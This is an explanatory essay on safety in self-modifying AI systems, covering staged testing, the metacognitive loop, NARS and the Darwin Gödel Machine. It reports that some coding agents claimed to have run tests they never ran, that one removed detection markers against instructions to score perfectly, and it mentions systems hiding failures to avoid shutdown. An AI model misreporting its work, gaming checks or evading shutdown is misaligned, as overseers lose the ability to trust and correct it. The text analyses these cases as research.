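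A change is worse if it damages the system's ability to correct itself. If a new rule affects what the system counts as a success, later failures may no longer lower the rule's rating. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber try to prevent this by giving the system basic drives that it cannot delete. They admit that careful programming cannot stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its drives, for example by altering its own hardware.

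Their main reply is to control the order in which the system faces danger. Kumar describes a plan to teach the system in stages, test what it has understood after each one, and then move on, repeat the stage or redesign the system. The robot might first practise on a simulated staircase, then on two low foam steps, and only later on real stairs. People train surgeons and pilots in stages for similar reasons. Staged teaching moves much of the responsibility from programmers to teachers, two roles that Steunebrink (2017) also distinguishes in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*.

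Graded tests limit the harm from early mistakes, but they don't establish that the last test resembles the world outside. Steunebrink objects to proofs because designers cannot foresee every environment a system will meet. The people who design its tests cannot foresee them either. A capable system might also behave differently under test. Steunebrink attended a workshop, described by Kumar, whose programme included a warning that systems able to plan may have an incentive to hide failures that would lead people to shut them down.

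Steunebrink and his co-authors say that their approach "trivializes the search" for beneficial and safe changes. That seems right for changes whose effects people can undo, but too strong for the few with irreversible effects. For those, it makes sense to rely on a safeguard that the system does not learn. For example, a gate across the stairs protects a robot regardless of what it believes, and an engineer can check the gate much more easily than the robot's mind.

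### The metacognitive loop

Tests before release also do not help a system that goes wrong later because its surroundings have changed. Michael Anderson, Tim Oates, Donald Perlis and their colleagues designed the *metacognitive loop* for this problem. It grew out of the same interest in reasoning about one's own mistakes as Perlis's active logic, and it has three steps:

1. *Notice* that something has not gone as expected.
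2. *Assess* what kind of problem it is and how serious.
3. *Guide* a response, such as trying again, asking for help or learning the task afresh.

In experiments published in 2006, they added the loop to standard reinforcement learners. Each learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards or penalties in two of the corners. After 10,000 steps the experimenters changed the rewards, in some runs turning the good corner into the bad one. An ordinary learner unlearns its old behavior gradually. A learner with the simplest version of the loop detected that its rewards no longer matched its expectations, discarded what it had learned and started again. The learners with the loop generally performed better, especially after drastic changes. Starting again is wasteful after a slight change, and the best results came from a version that first estimated the size of the change.

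NARS could use something similar, since it is slow to abandon a well-tested rule. Suppose that k = 1 and a rule fails three times in a row after 100 successes. If the system detected these failures and used the doubt operation to reduce the rule's confidence to 0.5, one more failure would lower the rule's expectation to 0.49. This is perhaps the best argument for finishing the doubt operation.

The loop relies on expectations and thresholds that somebody chose or the system learned. If a rule works 90 percent of the time, three failures in a row will happen by chance about nine times in 10,000 uses, and with a threshold of three the system would throw away good evidence each time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but make the system slower to detect a real change. The loop also detects mistakes only after they happen, so it can't prevent a first mistake that the system doesn't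 survive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the best-known recent system for self-modification, uses benchmark tests instead of proof. It works with coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Because the agent is itself software, it can edit its own code. It changes the tools and procedures around the language model but leaves the model the same.

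The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

1. Select one or more agents from the archive as parents.
2. Let each parent modify a copy of its own code, which gives a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code, and discard it otherwise.

An agent can stay in the archive without outperforming its parent, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. By contrast, a Gödel machine would reject any change it could not prove to be an improvement.

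Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began making several attempts and choosing among them. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, which supports Wang's point that checking changes to oneself takes substantial resources.

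Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. If 80 equally good agents each solved 40 percent of 200 tasks on average, and their results were independent, luck alone would put the highest score at about 48 percent. Those 8 points are too few to explain a rise of 30. The best agent also outperformed the original when both used a different language model, so most of the gain is probably real. The scores themselves are low by the standards of newer models.

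Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers found out because they could inspect its code. No harm resulted because they had run everything in an isolated environment.

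Proof would not necessarily have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function had penalized detected false claims, the machine could have correctly proved that removing the markers would raise its utility. Tests and proofs both compare a change with a standard that people wrote, and that standard can be wrong.

One of several successors, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, rates an agent by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It favors building on an agent that scores 35 percent and has descendants scoring about 50 over one that scores 40 and has descendants scoring about 42. In the original system, the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were fixed, rather like the meta level of NARS. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, made the modification procedure editable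 too, with gains in more than one domain.

Wang and colleagues have suggested a more limited use of evolution, which they expect might one day choose the numerical settings of NARS and so reach values that no single system could learn in its lifetime. Each system would keep its rules while it ran, and selection would act between one system and the next. Somebody would still have to choose the tests that determine which settings survive.
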